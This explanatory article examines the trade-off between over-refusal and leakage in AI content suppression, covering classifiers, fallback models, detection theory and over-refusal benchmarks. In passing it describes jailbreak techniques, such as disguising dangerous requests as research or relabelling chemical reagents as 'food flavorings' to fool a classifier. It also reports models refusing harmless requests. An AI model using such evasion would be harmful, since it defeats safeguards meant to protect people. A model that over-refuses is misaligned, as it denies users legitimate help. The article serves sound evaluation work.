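# Choosing operating points between over-refusal and leakage in AI content suppression

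## What is being chosen when a model is set to block a subject?

Developers of large AI models use content suppression to try to stop the models from giving out certain content, such as help with weapons or with breaking into computer systems. They can train the model to refuse such requests, run filters alongside it, pass risky requests to a weaker model, or try to keep the knowledge out of the model. Each method blocks some harmless requests and lets some forbidden content through, often when a user rewords the question.

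The target concept is the content that a developer wants to block, however the user words the request. One example is help with making a dangerous pathogen. Benign neighbours are harmless requests that resemble the target concept in words or subject. In this example, they include a student's question about how a virus enters a cell, a patient's question about what a raised white-cell count means in a pasted lab result, and a vaccine researcher's question about how to grow a virus in culture.

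The student and the patient resemble an attacker only superficially, but the researcher resembles one more closely because legitimate research can involve dangerous materials. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by the maker of the Claude models, points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Capable attackers know this and can present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

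### Where suppression acts

Trained refusal acts inside the model. After the main training, the developer trains the model further on harmful requests paired with refusals, and it learns to decline similar requests. This works poorly against people who try to get round it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to slip past a model's safeguards, and the model on its own blocked only 14% of them. The set included many of the most effective known attacks, so the figure for blunt requests would be higher. The same training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, a routine question in which "kill" means stopping a program.

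A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads the request, the answer or both, and scores how likely they are to contain target content. Anthropic trained its 2025 classifiers on artificial examples that it generated from written rules, which allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The classifiers reduced the success rate of the jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that read only answers. The paper's newer classifier reads each answer together with the question.

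Under fallback, when a classifier fires, the system hands the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with this design in June 2026. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, as of September, Claude Opus 5 takes over blocked biology requests and the older Opus 4.8 takes over those about offensive hacking. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until they switch back. The classifiers also check files and search results that the model reads, so the patient could trigger a fallback with a document that someone else wrote. For a harmless user, a weaker model's answer is much better than none but still less than they asked for. Fallback protects against an attacker only to the extent that the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability.

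Removing knowledge is the most drastic option. The developer filters dangerous material out of the training data or tries to make a finished model "unlearn" it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, has reservations about both methods. Removing data on pathogens also removes knowledge a model needs for vaccine work. A model may infer the missing knowledge from what remains, a modest amount of further training can restore what was unlearned, and a user can paste the missing material into the conversation. Mistakes are also harder to notice, because a student whose question is too close to the removed material may get a vague or wrong answer instead of a refusal.

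Companies usually combine several of these. OpenAI, for instance, wrote in September 2026 that it had trained its Astra model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and had added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. Any one layer can then block a harmless request, while target content leaks only if it gets past all of them, so what matters to users is the error rate of the whole system.

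### Counting the two errors

In an invented example, a model receives 10,000 requests in a day, of which 50 seek the target concept and the rest are harmless. The model either blocks or answers each request, so there are four possible cases.

| | Target requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 45 (correct blocks) | 155 (over-refusal) |
| Answered | 5 (leakage) | 9,795 (correct answers) |
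| Total | 50 | 9,950 |

Over-refusal means blocking, refusing or downgrading a harmless request, so a fallback counts. Leakage is target content that gets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the system blocks, here 155 out of 9,950, or about 1.6%. Recall is the share of target requests that it blocks, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The leakage rate is the remaining 10%. Each rate uses counts from only one column of the table.

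The block rate is the easiest figure for a company to calculate, and it combines harmful and harmless requests. This system blocked 200 of 10,000 requests, or 2%. A large part of the figure's appeal is that nobody has to decide which requests were harmful, but it is not a false positive rate. Another system might also block 200 requests but catch only 5 of the 50 attackers, along with 195 harmless users, for a recall of 10%. If all 10,000 requests had come from attackers in a hacking contest, a 2% block rate would include no over-refusals.

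Even the correct figure of 1.6% can mislead, because most of the 9,950 harmless requests are about subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets, which no biology filter would block. If 250 of them concern biology and all 155 over-refusals are among those, the false positive rate for harmless biology questions is 62%.

Real figures need to be read with the same care. Cunningham and colleagues report a "flag rate", the proportion of all queries refused, of 0.05% in a month's trial on live traffic. During development, they adjusted classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats. Few people in these chats are asking for weapons, so 0.1% is probably close to the false positive rate for everyday use, but it is a poor guide to the rate for scientists. One classifier, a probe that uses the protected model's internal activity and needs little compute,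 flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the alternatives did, although the researchers had set them all to the same 0.1% rate on WildChat.

The launch figures for Fable 5 are a starker example. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, at a time when it was deliberately sending most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. That figure covers sessions on all subjects, and a biology student would have triggered the safeguards far more often than a novelist. It also counts sessions rather than requests, and a session can contain many requests.

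### Thresholds, visible and invisible

A classifier produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system starts blocking. Suppose the student's question scores 0.1, the patient's 0.2 and the vaccine researcher's 0.7. An attacker who asks outright scores 0.9, while one who poses as a scientist scores 0.6. With the threshold at 0.8, the system allows all three harmless users but blocks only one of the two attackers. At 0.5, it blocks both attackers but also the researcher. No threshold blocks both attackers and allows the researcher, because the researcher scores higher than the disguised attacker.

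A system's operating point is its false positive rate and recall at the chosen threshold. In the example, the choice is between a 0% false positive rate with 50% recall and a 33% false positive rate with 100% recall. A classifier would have to score the researcher below the attacker to do better than either. The main tools in detection theory for distinguishing such an improvement from a change of threshold are the ROC curve and a measure of separation called d′.

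A system can also have more than one threshold. In the final design of Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system refuses if a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds a second threshold. A harmless request that trips only the first threshold uses some extra computing time, but the user still gets an answer.

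A model that relies on trained refusal has no numeric threshold to adjust, but anyone can measure its operating point by sending it a batch of harmless requests and a batch of target requests and counting the refusals in each. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) did this for 21 models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. One of the models, Llama-3-8B, declined to build a website because it would feature "debatable content". Airavata, which had the highest over-refusal rate, still complied with 11.70% of harmful requests. Across the 21 models, over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests had almost no correlation (r = −0.032), so a model that refuses a lot is not necessarily safe. Any one model might still comply with more harmful requests if it were adjusted to refuse less. The models differ both in how strict they are and in how well they tell requests apart, and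 a comparison between models doesn't separate the two.

Much of an invisible operating point comes from the training data. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), the harmful requests that developers use as training examples also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to both. Small changes to the data can therefore move the operating point. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the model refusals in such a dataset into a stock phrase and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Training only on the explanations reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level.

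Written policy also sets an operating point when developers turn it into training data, as Anthropic does with the rules for its classifiers. So does a system prompt, the standing instructions a business puts before every conversation. A hospital might tell a model to discuss clinical matters freely, while a school tells the same model to avoid medical topics. Each has chosen an operating point, most likely without measuring it. Developers who filter training data also set a threshold for how suspicious a document must look before they discard it.

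### Policy or mistake

Fable 5 would probably have sent the vaccine researcher's question to a weaker model. Whether that would be an error depends on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic defines one as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. The researcher's question is within that scope, because Anthropic wants the classifier to catch virology, toxicology and molecular design, which it lists as dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve good or harmful ends. Given the same facts, Anthropic would count the result as a correct detection, and the researcher would count it as a false positive because they consider the request harmless.

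Scope is a policy choice about what belongs in the target column, and classifier error is a failure to carry out that choice, as when the system blocks the student. Redefining the scope can change published rates a great deal, even if every user receives the same answer as before. Suppose that 120 of the 9,950 harmless requests in the table came from professional researchers, and that the system blocked 100 of those. If the developer declares such work in scope, the 120 requests move to the target column. The false positive rate then drops from 1.6% to about 0.6% (55 of 9,830), and recall falls from 90% to 85% (145 of 170).

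Anthropic has published the scope of its block on hacking in unusual detail, dividing uses into four bands. The top band is prohibited use, such as writing ransomware. The next is high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing, where a company pays someone to break into its systems to find weak points. Anthropic acknowledges that this is everyday work for security professionals, but its policy is to block it until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts. The bottom band is benign use, such as debugging and installing patches, and a block there counts as a false positive, meaning an error by the classifier.

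The remaining band, low-risk dual use, does not fit this division neatly. It covers activities such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but deliberately blocks a large fraction of them as part of what it calls a safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) refers to these deliberate blocks as false positives. A company can therefore intend a block and still record it as an error, so "false positive" in a company's post does not necessarily mean "malfunction".

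The scope of a block can depend on who is asking as well as what they ask. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduces Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to the public and sends life-science research questions to a weaker model. Mythos is for vetted life scientists and has safeguards designed for professional research. At launch, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants and planned to admit more. If the vaccine researcher is admitted, she will get a full answer to the question that the system blocked last week. Until then, even a classifier that made no mistakes would keep blocking her, because Anthropic intends to block such questions from the public.

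## How does detection theory tell a better detector from a stricter one?

Once a developer has settled the scope of a block, the remaining errors depend on how well the system tells target requests from harmless ones and on how readily it blocks. Metz (2006), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, imagines two equally skilled radiologists reading mammograms for breast cancer. One recommends a biopsy at the slightest hint of abnormality, so she finds more cancers than her colleague but also orders more biopsies on healthy women. If we counted only the cancers found, she would seem more skilled, though she is only stricter. Comparing false positive rates as well doesn't always show which of two radiologists is better, because one with both higher recall and a higher false positive rate could be more skilled, equally skilled or less skilled than the other.

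Signal detection theory separates a detector's skill from its strictness. It grew out of work on radar and other receivers. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, asked how an observer should decide whether a varying voltage contains a signal or only noise. Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan. Their colleague there, Spike Tanner, took the idea into psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli, according to Acoustics Today (2021). David Green and John Swets extended it into a general theory of detection, which they set out in a 1966 textbook. By 1988 Swets was using it to compare diagnostic systems as different as medical scans, weather forecasts and lie detectors. In this literature, the "hit rate" is recall and the "false alarm rate" is the false positive rate.

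### From two sets of scores to a curve

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for target requests follow another with a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is d′, so here d′ is 3. The two distributions overlap, and a score of 1.5 is equally likely in either group.

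The system blocks every request that scores above a threshold t. Its false positive rate is the part of the harmless curve to the right of t, and its recall is the part of the target curve to the right of t. If Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, which any spreadsheet can work out, then:

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

recall = 1 − Φ(t − 3) = Φ(3 − t)

To block only 1% of harmless requests, the developer needs a threshold of 2.326, because 99% of harmless scores fall below it. That threshold is 0.674 standard deviations below the target mean of 3. About 75% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so recall is about 75%. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

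| Harmless requests blocked | Threshold (t) | Target mean minus threshold (3 − t) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 1.355 | 91% |
| 1% | 2.326 | 0.674 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | −0.090 | 46% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the system blocks nothing, and ends at the top right, where it blocks everything. A system that blocked requests at random would block equal shares of the requests it should block and those it should allow, so it would lie on the diagonal between those corners.

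Changing a detector's threshold moves its operating point along its ROC curve. A system that blocks 5% of harmless requests and 91% of target requests may be the same detector as one that blocks 1% of harmless requests and 75% of target requests, with a stricter threshold. A system that blocked 91% of target requests and 1% of harmless ones would be a better detector, because no threshold on the original gives that result. The fair way to compare two systems is to adjust one until their false positive rates match, then compare recall. A detector whose curve is higher everywhere is better at any false positive rate.

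The comparison requires the detector's scores. If the developer had kept only the yes-or-no verdicts from the 1% setting and now wanted to block more requests, they could only pick the extra ones at random. Raising the false positive rate to 5% this way would lift recall from 75% to just 76%, whereas lowering the threshold would have lifted it to 91%.

Real classifiers often give scores between 0 and 1, which can't follow a normal distribution exactly. But the ROC curve depends only on the order in which the classifier ranks requests, so rescaling the scores without changing that order doesn't change the curve. As Metz explains, we need to assume only that some such rescaling would make both distributions roughly normal.

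### The best rule for a given false positive rate

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson (1933) showed how to get the highest possible recall at any permitted false positive rate. Their result, now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma, is to block the requests with the highest likelihood ratios, down to the cutoff that uses up the permitted rate. The likelihood ratio for a given kind of request is its share of all target requests divided by its share of all harmless requests.

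An invented example with four kinds of request shows why.

| Kind of request | Share of harmless requests | Share of target requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| B | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| C | 3% | 36% | 12 |
| D | 94% | 14% | 0.15 |

A developer who is willing to block 3% of harmless requests can reach that limit by blocking either kind C alone or kinds A and B together. Blocking A and B catches 50% of target requests. Blocking C catches only 36%, even though more attackers send it than any other kind.

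The likelihood-ratio rule catches at least as many target requests as any other rule with the same false positive rate. To prove this, we can set aside the requests that both rules block. Because the false positive rates are equal, the remaining requests blocked by each rule include the same number of harmless ones. Those blocked only by the likelihood-ratio rule have ratios at or above the cutoff, while those blocked only by the other rule have ratios below it. The likelihood-ratio rule therefore catches at least as many target requests for the same number of harmless ones.

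Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, gives another proof, which he credits to Fox. Suppose the aim is to maximize recall minus W times the false positive rate, where W is a chosen weight. Blocking a kind of request adds the fraction of target requests that are of that kind and subtracts W times the fraction of harmless requests that are. The total is highest when the system blocks exactly the kinds that make a positive contribution, which are those with a likelihood ratio above W.

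In the d′ = 3 example, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is the height of the target curve there divided by the height of the harmless curve, which simplifies to exp(3x − 4.5). This ratio rises with x, so blocking everything above a threshold score is the same as blocking everything above a threshold likelihood ratio. No other rule based on that score would catch more targets at the same false-positive rate, though a different score might. Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio of every possible request, so a classifier can only estimate how requests rank by it, and it loses recall where it ranks them wrongly.

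The lemma doesn't specify which false positive rate to permit. Neyman and Pearson compared that choice to Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a court should need to convict a prisoner. They wrote that mathematics could show how to control the two risks, but that the balance between them "must be left to the investigator".

The slope of the ROC curve shows how much recall rises for each increase in the false positive rate. If the developer lowers the threshold slightly, the system starts to block requests in a thin strip of scores. Recall rises by the height of the target curve times the width of the strip, and the false positive rate rises by the height of the harmless curve times the same width. The width cancels out when the first increase is divided by the second, so the slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold. In the example, the slope is about 118 where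 the system blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, 12 at 1% and 1.5 at 5%. Blocking one more harmless request in every 10,000 therefore raises recall by just over a percentage point at the 0.1% setting, but by less than a fiftieth of a point at 5%. The best threshold depends on how rare target requests are and how much worse a leak is than an over-refusal.

### d′ from one pair of rates

Outsiders rarely see a whole curve. If both sets of scores are normal with equal spread, one operating point is enough to recover d′:

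d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z is the inverse of Φ, so z(p) is the value with a share p of the standard normal distribution below it. For recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives 0.674 − (−2.326) = 3. The other two rows of the first table also give 3.

The formula gives a d′ of 3.4 for the invented system that caught 45 of 50 attackers and 0.8 for the one that caught 5, though both had a 2% block rate. Airavata, the model that refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, has a d′ of about 1.4 on those tests. A detector with a d′ of 3 could match its recall while blocking about 3.5% of harmless requests.

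But d′ describes a detector together with a particular set of requests. The invented system that caught 45 attackers also blocked 155 of 250 harmless biology questions. If those are the only harmless requests counted, its d′ falls from 3.4 to 1.0. Metz notes the same dependence in radiology, where the height of the curve varies with the mix of early and advanced disease among the patients. A d′ measured on everyday chat is therefore not comparable to one measured on scientists' questions.

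The assumption of equal spread can also fail, because target requests may vary more than harmless ones. Some attackers are blatant and others are subtle. Suppose a second, "wide" detector gives harmless requests the same scores as before but gives target requests scores with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.5.

| Harmless requests blocked | Recall, d′ = 3 detector | Recall, wide detector | Formula's d′ for the wide detector |
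|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 83% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 75% | 75% | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 46% | 64% | 3.5 |

If an evaluator measured the wide detector at 5%, and again after the developer had raised the threshold to reach 0.1%, the evaluator would conclude from the formula that the detector had improved a good deal, even though only the threshold had changed. At 1%, the two detectors have practically the same pair of rates, so no calculation from that pair could distinguish them.

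Measuring at several thresholds solves this. In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy recommends plotting z(recall) against z(false positive rate). Normal distributions give a straight line, with a slope of 1 if the spreads are equal. For the wide detector, the slope is 1/2.5, or 0.4. Human observers have no visible score, so researchers ask them to rate their confidence, say from one to five, and treat each step as a threshold. For a model that relies on trained refusal, an evaluator could send each request many times and use the share of refusals as a rough score.

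Landy also points out that when the spreads are unequal, the wider curve is higher at both ends, so the ideal rule blocks very low scores as well as very high ones. For the wide detector, scores below about −3.2 are more typical of target requests than of harmless ones. This effect may only result from the assumed bell curve, so blocking the most innocent-looking requests would be unwise without real data from that end of the scale.

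A mixture of different kinds of target causes more trouble in practice. Suppose half of the target requests are direct, with a d′ of 3, and half are skilfully reworded, with a d′ of 1. With the threshold set to block 1% of harmless requests, the system catches 75% of the direct requests and 9% of the reworded ones, or 42% overall. The formula gives a d′ of 2.1 for the combined requests, which describes neither group. If every attacker then learns to reword requests this skilfully, recall drops from 42% to 9% without any change by the developer.

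The Neyman-Pearson lemma has the same limit, because it identifies the best rule against only one fully specified alternative. Neyman and Pearson illustrated a case with two alternatives in which the best region for detecting one was not the best for detecting the other. A developer who knows how often each alternative occurs can treat the mixture as a single alternative and apply the lemma, but attackers control those proportions and have a strong incentive to change them.

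The formula fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, as happens whenever a test finds no leaks, because z is then infinite. Landy describes a common fix, adding half a request to both the blocked and the answered counts in the affected group. Another version always adds half to all four counts, which its proponent considers less biased. The choice hardly matters with ordinary data. For 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in 60, the second version changes d′ from 1.17 to 1.15.

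With perfect scores, the half-request repair produces a d′ that mostly reflects the size of the test. Suppose a system has a well-measured false positive rate of 1%. If it blocks all 100 of 100 target requests, its repaired d′ is 4.9. If it blocks all 1,000 of 1,000, the figure is 5.6. A developer could therefore raise the reported d′ just by running a longer test, as long as nothing leaks. Reporting the number of requests and stating that none got through is more informative.

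### When the area under the curve misleads

Researchers often summarise a whole ROC curve by the area under it, the AUC, which is 0.5 for random blocking and 1 for a perfect detector. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen target request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A target request with score c outranks a random harmless request with probability equal to the share of harmless scores below c, and averaging that share over all target requests gives the area. The d′ = 3 detector has an AUC of 0.98, so it ranks about one pair in sixty wrongly.

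At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the wide detector catches 64% of target requests and the other detector catches 46%, even though the wide detector has a clearly lower AUC, at 0.93. The two curves cross at a false positive rate of about 1%, and the AUC gives 99% of its weight to the range above that. Much of this range is irrelevant to content suppression, since few developers would run a filter that blocked a fifth of all harmless requests. Metz warns that AUC can mislead in this way for medical tests whose curves cross.

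Partial area avoids the problem by counting only the area within a chosen range of false positive rates. Between 0 and 1%, the largest possible area is 0.01. The d′ = 3 detector scores 0.0063 and the wide detector 0.0070, which reverses their ranking. Dividing by 0.01 gives their average recall over the range, 63% and 70%. Researchers use both the raw and the divided versions, so a published figure means little unless the paper states the version and the range.

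Recall at a fixed false positive rate is simpler still, and each row of the tables above is an example. Metz reports that radiology made little use of it, partly because doctors could not agree on a rate. He also objects on theoretical grounds that detectors should be compared at equal slopes. At a 1% false positive rate, the slope is 12 for the d′ = 3 detector but 4.8 for the wide one. A developer who thinks 12 is the right slope would raise the wide detector's threshold until it blocked about 0.4% of harmless requests, with recall of 70%. Comparing the detectors at the same rate hides the difference in their best settings.

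That objection matters less to developers with a firm limit on over-refusal, and comparing detectors at a fixed refusal rate is easy to follow. Developers still have to decide which harmless requests the limit applies to. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers to the same 0.1% refusal rate on everyday WildChat conversations, but one of their probes flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the alternatives did. A second limit, measured on benign neighbours, would have revealed the difference.

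## How is over-refusal measured, and why do the measures disagree?

The choice of harmless requests can affect a measured over-refusal rate as much as the choice of model. Llama-2-7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, refused 7% of the harmless requests in one test and 87% in another. Researchers write such requests by hand, generate them with other models, or look at what a system blocks in real traffic.

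### Where the harmless requests come from

*XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, has 250 safe prompts in ten groups of 25, plus 200 unsafe prompts, all written by hand. Each safe group looks dangerous for a different reason. One uses words that also have a violent meaning, and another asks for private facts about fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's criminal history. The unsafe prompts expose a model that does well on the safe ones only because it answers everything. The researchers blamed the false refusals they found on "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words. By 2024, Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all 250 safe prompts, so XSTest now mostly catches crude failures. It is also too small to measure low refusal rates, because one refusal in 250 is 0.4%.

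*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used models to generate 80,000 prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote toxic requests in ten categories, then rewrote each one into five versions that were meant to be safe but look unsafe. For instance, a question about breaking into a house became one from somebody who had lost their keys. Three other models acted as judges and voted on whether each new prompt was safe. If they voted that it was unsafe, the researchers had a model without safety training answer it, and kept the prompt if the judges found the answer harmless.

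Cui and colleagues also collected about 1,000 hard prompts, each of which at least three leading models had refused. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the full set and 91% of the hard set. The hard-set result is partly circular because Opus was one of the models used to select those prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the hard set exaggerates over-refusal and consider the full set closer to normal use. But the full set also consists of prompts written to provoke refusals, so neither set gives the rate that an ordinary user would experience. In 2025, Zhang, Xu and colleagues released FalseReject, another large generated set, which is also intended to help reduce over-refusal through structured reasoning about whether the context warrants a refusal.

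Real traffic reflects ordinary use, but refusals are rare in it. In a month's trial by Cunningham and colleagues, classifiers flagged 0.05% of live queries, so it would take about 200,000 queries to collect 100 flagged ones. Outsiders don't have that traffic, and someone has to read the flagged queries to decide which were harmless. When nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, because harmless queries are only some of those flagged. The rate for a particular group, such as biologists, could still be far higher. Users who are tired of refusals may also stop asking, which would lower the number of flags even if the system hasn't improved.

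### One model, six results

Llama-2-7B appears in OR-Bench, in the 2026 audit of open models in *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, and in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025). *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* introduced ParaGuard, a set of reworded prompts.

| Harmless requests | Method of scoring | Study | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, statements about demographic groups | Llama-3.3-70B as judge | *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* | 6.6% |
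| BOLD, prompts drawn from Wikipedia | Llama-3.3-70B as judge | *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* | 8.9% |
| OR-Bench, full set | Llama-3.3-70B as judge | *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* | 10.4% |
| OR-Bench, full set | Phrase matching | Cui and colleagues | 16.5% |
| ParaGuard | Phrase matching | Anonto and colleagues | 59.1% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | GPT-4 as judge | Cui and colleagues | 87.4% |

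The ParaGuard figure is probably so high because the researchers wrapped every prompt in a safety instruction. When Cui and colleagues added a system prompt telling four models to be safe as well as helpful, all four refused more harmless requests.

The two results for the full OR-Bench set are harder to explain, because phrase matching gave a higher rate than the audit's judge for Llama-2-7B but a lower one for Llama-3-8B (6.8% against 11.1%). The two studies therefore disagree about which model refuses more, and a fixed correction for phrase matching wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

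The choice of prompts can change how models rank, even when one judge scores every response. In the audit, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and 50% on ToxiGen, but only 0.6% on BOLD. An average can also hide higher refusal rates for prompts about particular groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless ToxiGen prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A similar model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

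Some of the disagreement may come from dividing by the wrong number of prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* gives Qwen-2.5-7B an over-refusal rate of 0.44% on XSTest, which is impossible with 250 safe prompts and one answer to each. Two refusals out of 450 would give 0.44%, and the other XSTest rates are also multiples of 1/450. The denominator therefore seems to be all 450 prompts, including the 200 unsafe ones. If so, Llama-3-8B's published rate of 4.2% should be 7.6%.

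### Do models that refuse more leak less?

Cui and colleagues found that models which refused more toxic prompts also refused more harmless ones. Across 32 models, the rankings by toxic and harmless refusals had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They concluded that most models trade over-refusal for safety. Two years later, the audit found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, which suggests almost no relationship. Because the audit measured compliance rather than refusal, a matching result would have been about −0.89.

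The audit's figure also comes from OR-Bench and its toxic prompts, so different harmful prompts can't explain the gap. The circular choice of hard prompts can't explain it either, because the rank correlation is still 0.88 in the full-set results that Cui and colleagues also published for 20 of their models.

The choice of statistic explains some of it. The audit's figure is a Pearson correlation, which a single extreme value can dominate, and Airavata is extreme: its over-refusal rate is nearly four times the next highest. Without Airavata, the correlation is −0.40. A Spearman correlation for all 21 models is −0.31. (The audit's text gives 0.26% as the lowest over-refusal rate, but its full results include Mistral-7B at 0.04%.)

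The two studies also measured harm differently. Cui and colleagues counted any answer to a toxic prompt as acceptance, while the audit counted only unsafe answers, so a reply that corrected a hateful premise counted against a model only in the first study. Llama-3.1-8B scored 9% by the first method and 0.5% by the second. Judging whether an answer is unsafe is also much less reliable than judging whether it is a refusal. Scores from the audit's two judge models correlated almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.990) but poorly on harmful compliance (r = 0.356). If the judges' errors were random and equally large, that much noise would shrink a true correlation of −0.89 to about −0.53.

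The audit's human check doesn't settle which judge to trust. One of the researchers reviewed 50 cases on which the judges disagreed and reported agreeing with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. Those counts add up to 88, so they can't both be right if the judges gave different labels and the researcher chose one in each case.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of models, since a correlation across models mostly reflects which ones the researchers included. Five models appear in both studies, and the studies broadly agree on how they rank for harm. Of these five, the two that refused the fewest harmless prompts in the audit also complied with the most harmful ones, as the trade-off would predict. Other models in the audit break the pattern. DeepSeek-R1-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B each refused fewer than 0.2% of harmless prompts, but DeepSeek-R1-32B complied with 16% of the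 harmful prompts and Qwen-2.5-32B with none.

Successive versions of one model better show what happens when a developer changes how strict the model is. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-3.5-turbo between March 2023 and January 2024. On OR-Bench's hard set, over-refusal dropped from 57% to 38% and then 13%, while acceptance of toxic prompts rose from 5% to 8% and then 38%. These rates give d′ values of 1.4, 1.7 and 1.4. The last version was less strict than the first, but no better at telling harmless requests from toxic ones.

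### Changing only the protein

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) controlled the subject matter more tightly. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each, which differ in the target protein and slightly in wording. In one task, the model plans a molecule that binds to a human protein in what they call the benign tier, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline tier, and a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus* in the dual-use tier. In May 2026, they sent all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and had other models label the answers.

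As a control, the researchers also wrote 15 should-refuse prompts, whose wording they keep private. These are requests for practical help with making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive reason given. Selected results show that the overall refusal rate is not very informative.

| Model | All 141 prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Should-refuse prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
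| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 refused most often but hardly distinguished between the tiers, with a d′ of 0.3. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate, but its d′ was 2.8. It also came first on the researchers' own measure, Youden's index. This index subtracts the benign refusal rate from the dual-use refusal rate, so it weighs the two equally.

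Benign refusals more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, but the benchmark couldn't detect any offsetting improvement in dual-use refusals because Opus 4.5 already refused 100% of those requests. Opus 4.7 might block more jailbreaks, but the benchmark contains none.

People can also disagree about whether models should refuse dual-use prompts. A molecule that binds to a toxin could be the start of an antidote, and Weidener and colleagues deliberately left the dual-use prompts with a legitimate research context. Someone who wants models to help with such research but refuse open requests for harm would use the should-refuse prompts as the target instead. By that standard, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's index rises from 0.13 to 0.92, close to Grok's 0.97, while GPT-5.4 Mini's falls from 0.38 to 0.06. Even the best score may not require much understanding, since a filter that looked up the names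 of dangerous proteins could separate the tiers perfectly.

The tests also measured everything between the user and the model. After adjusting for task and tier, the odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 6 to 78 when the analysis treats all answers from one model as related. Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's access path, meaning the model together with any filters around it, and not necessarily to the model alone. Of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals, 99.8% carried the reason code "safety policy". This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the scoring rules automatically assigned that code to answers that a filter had blocked.

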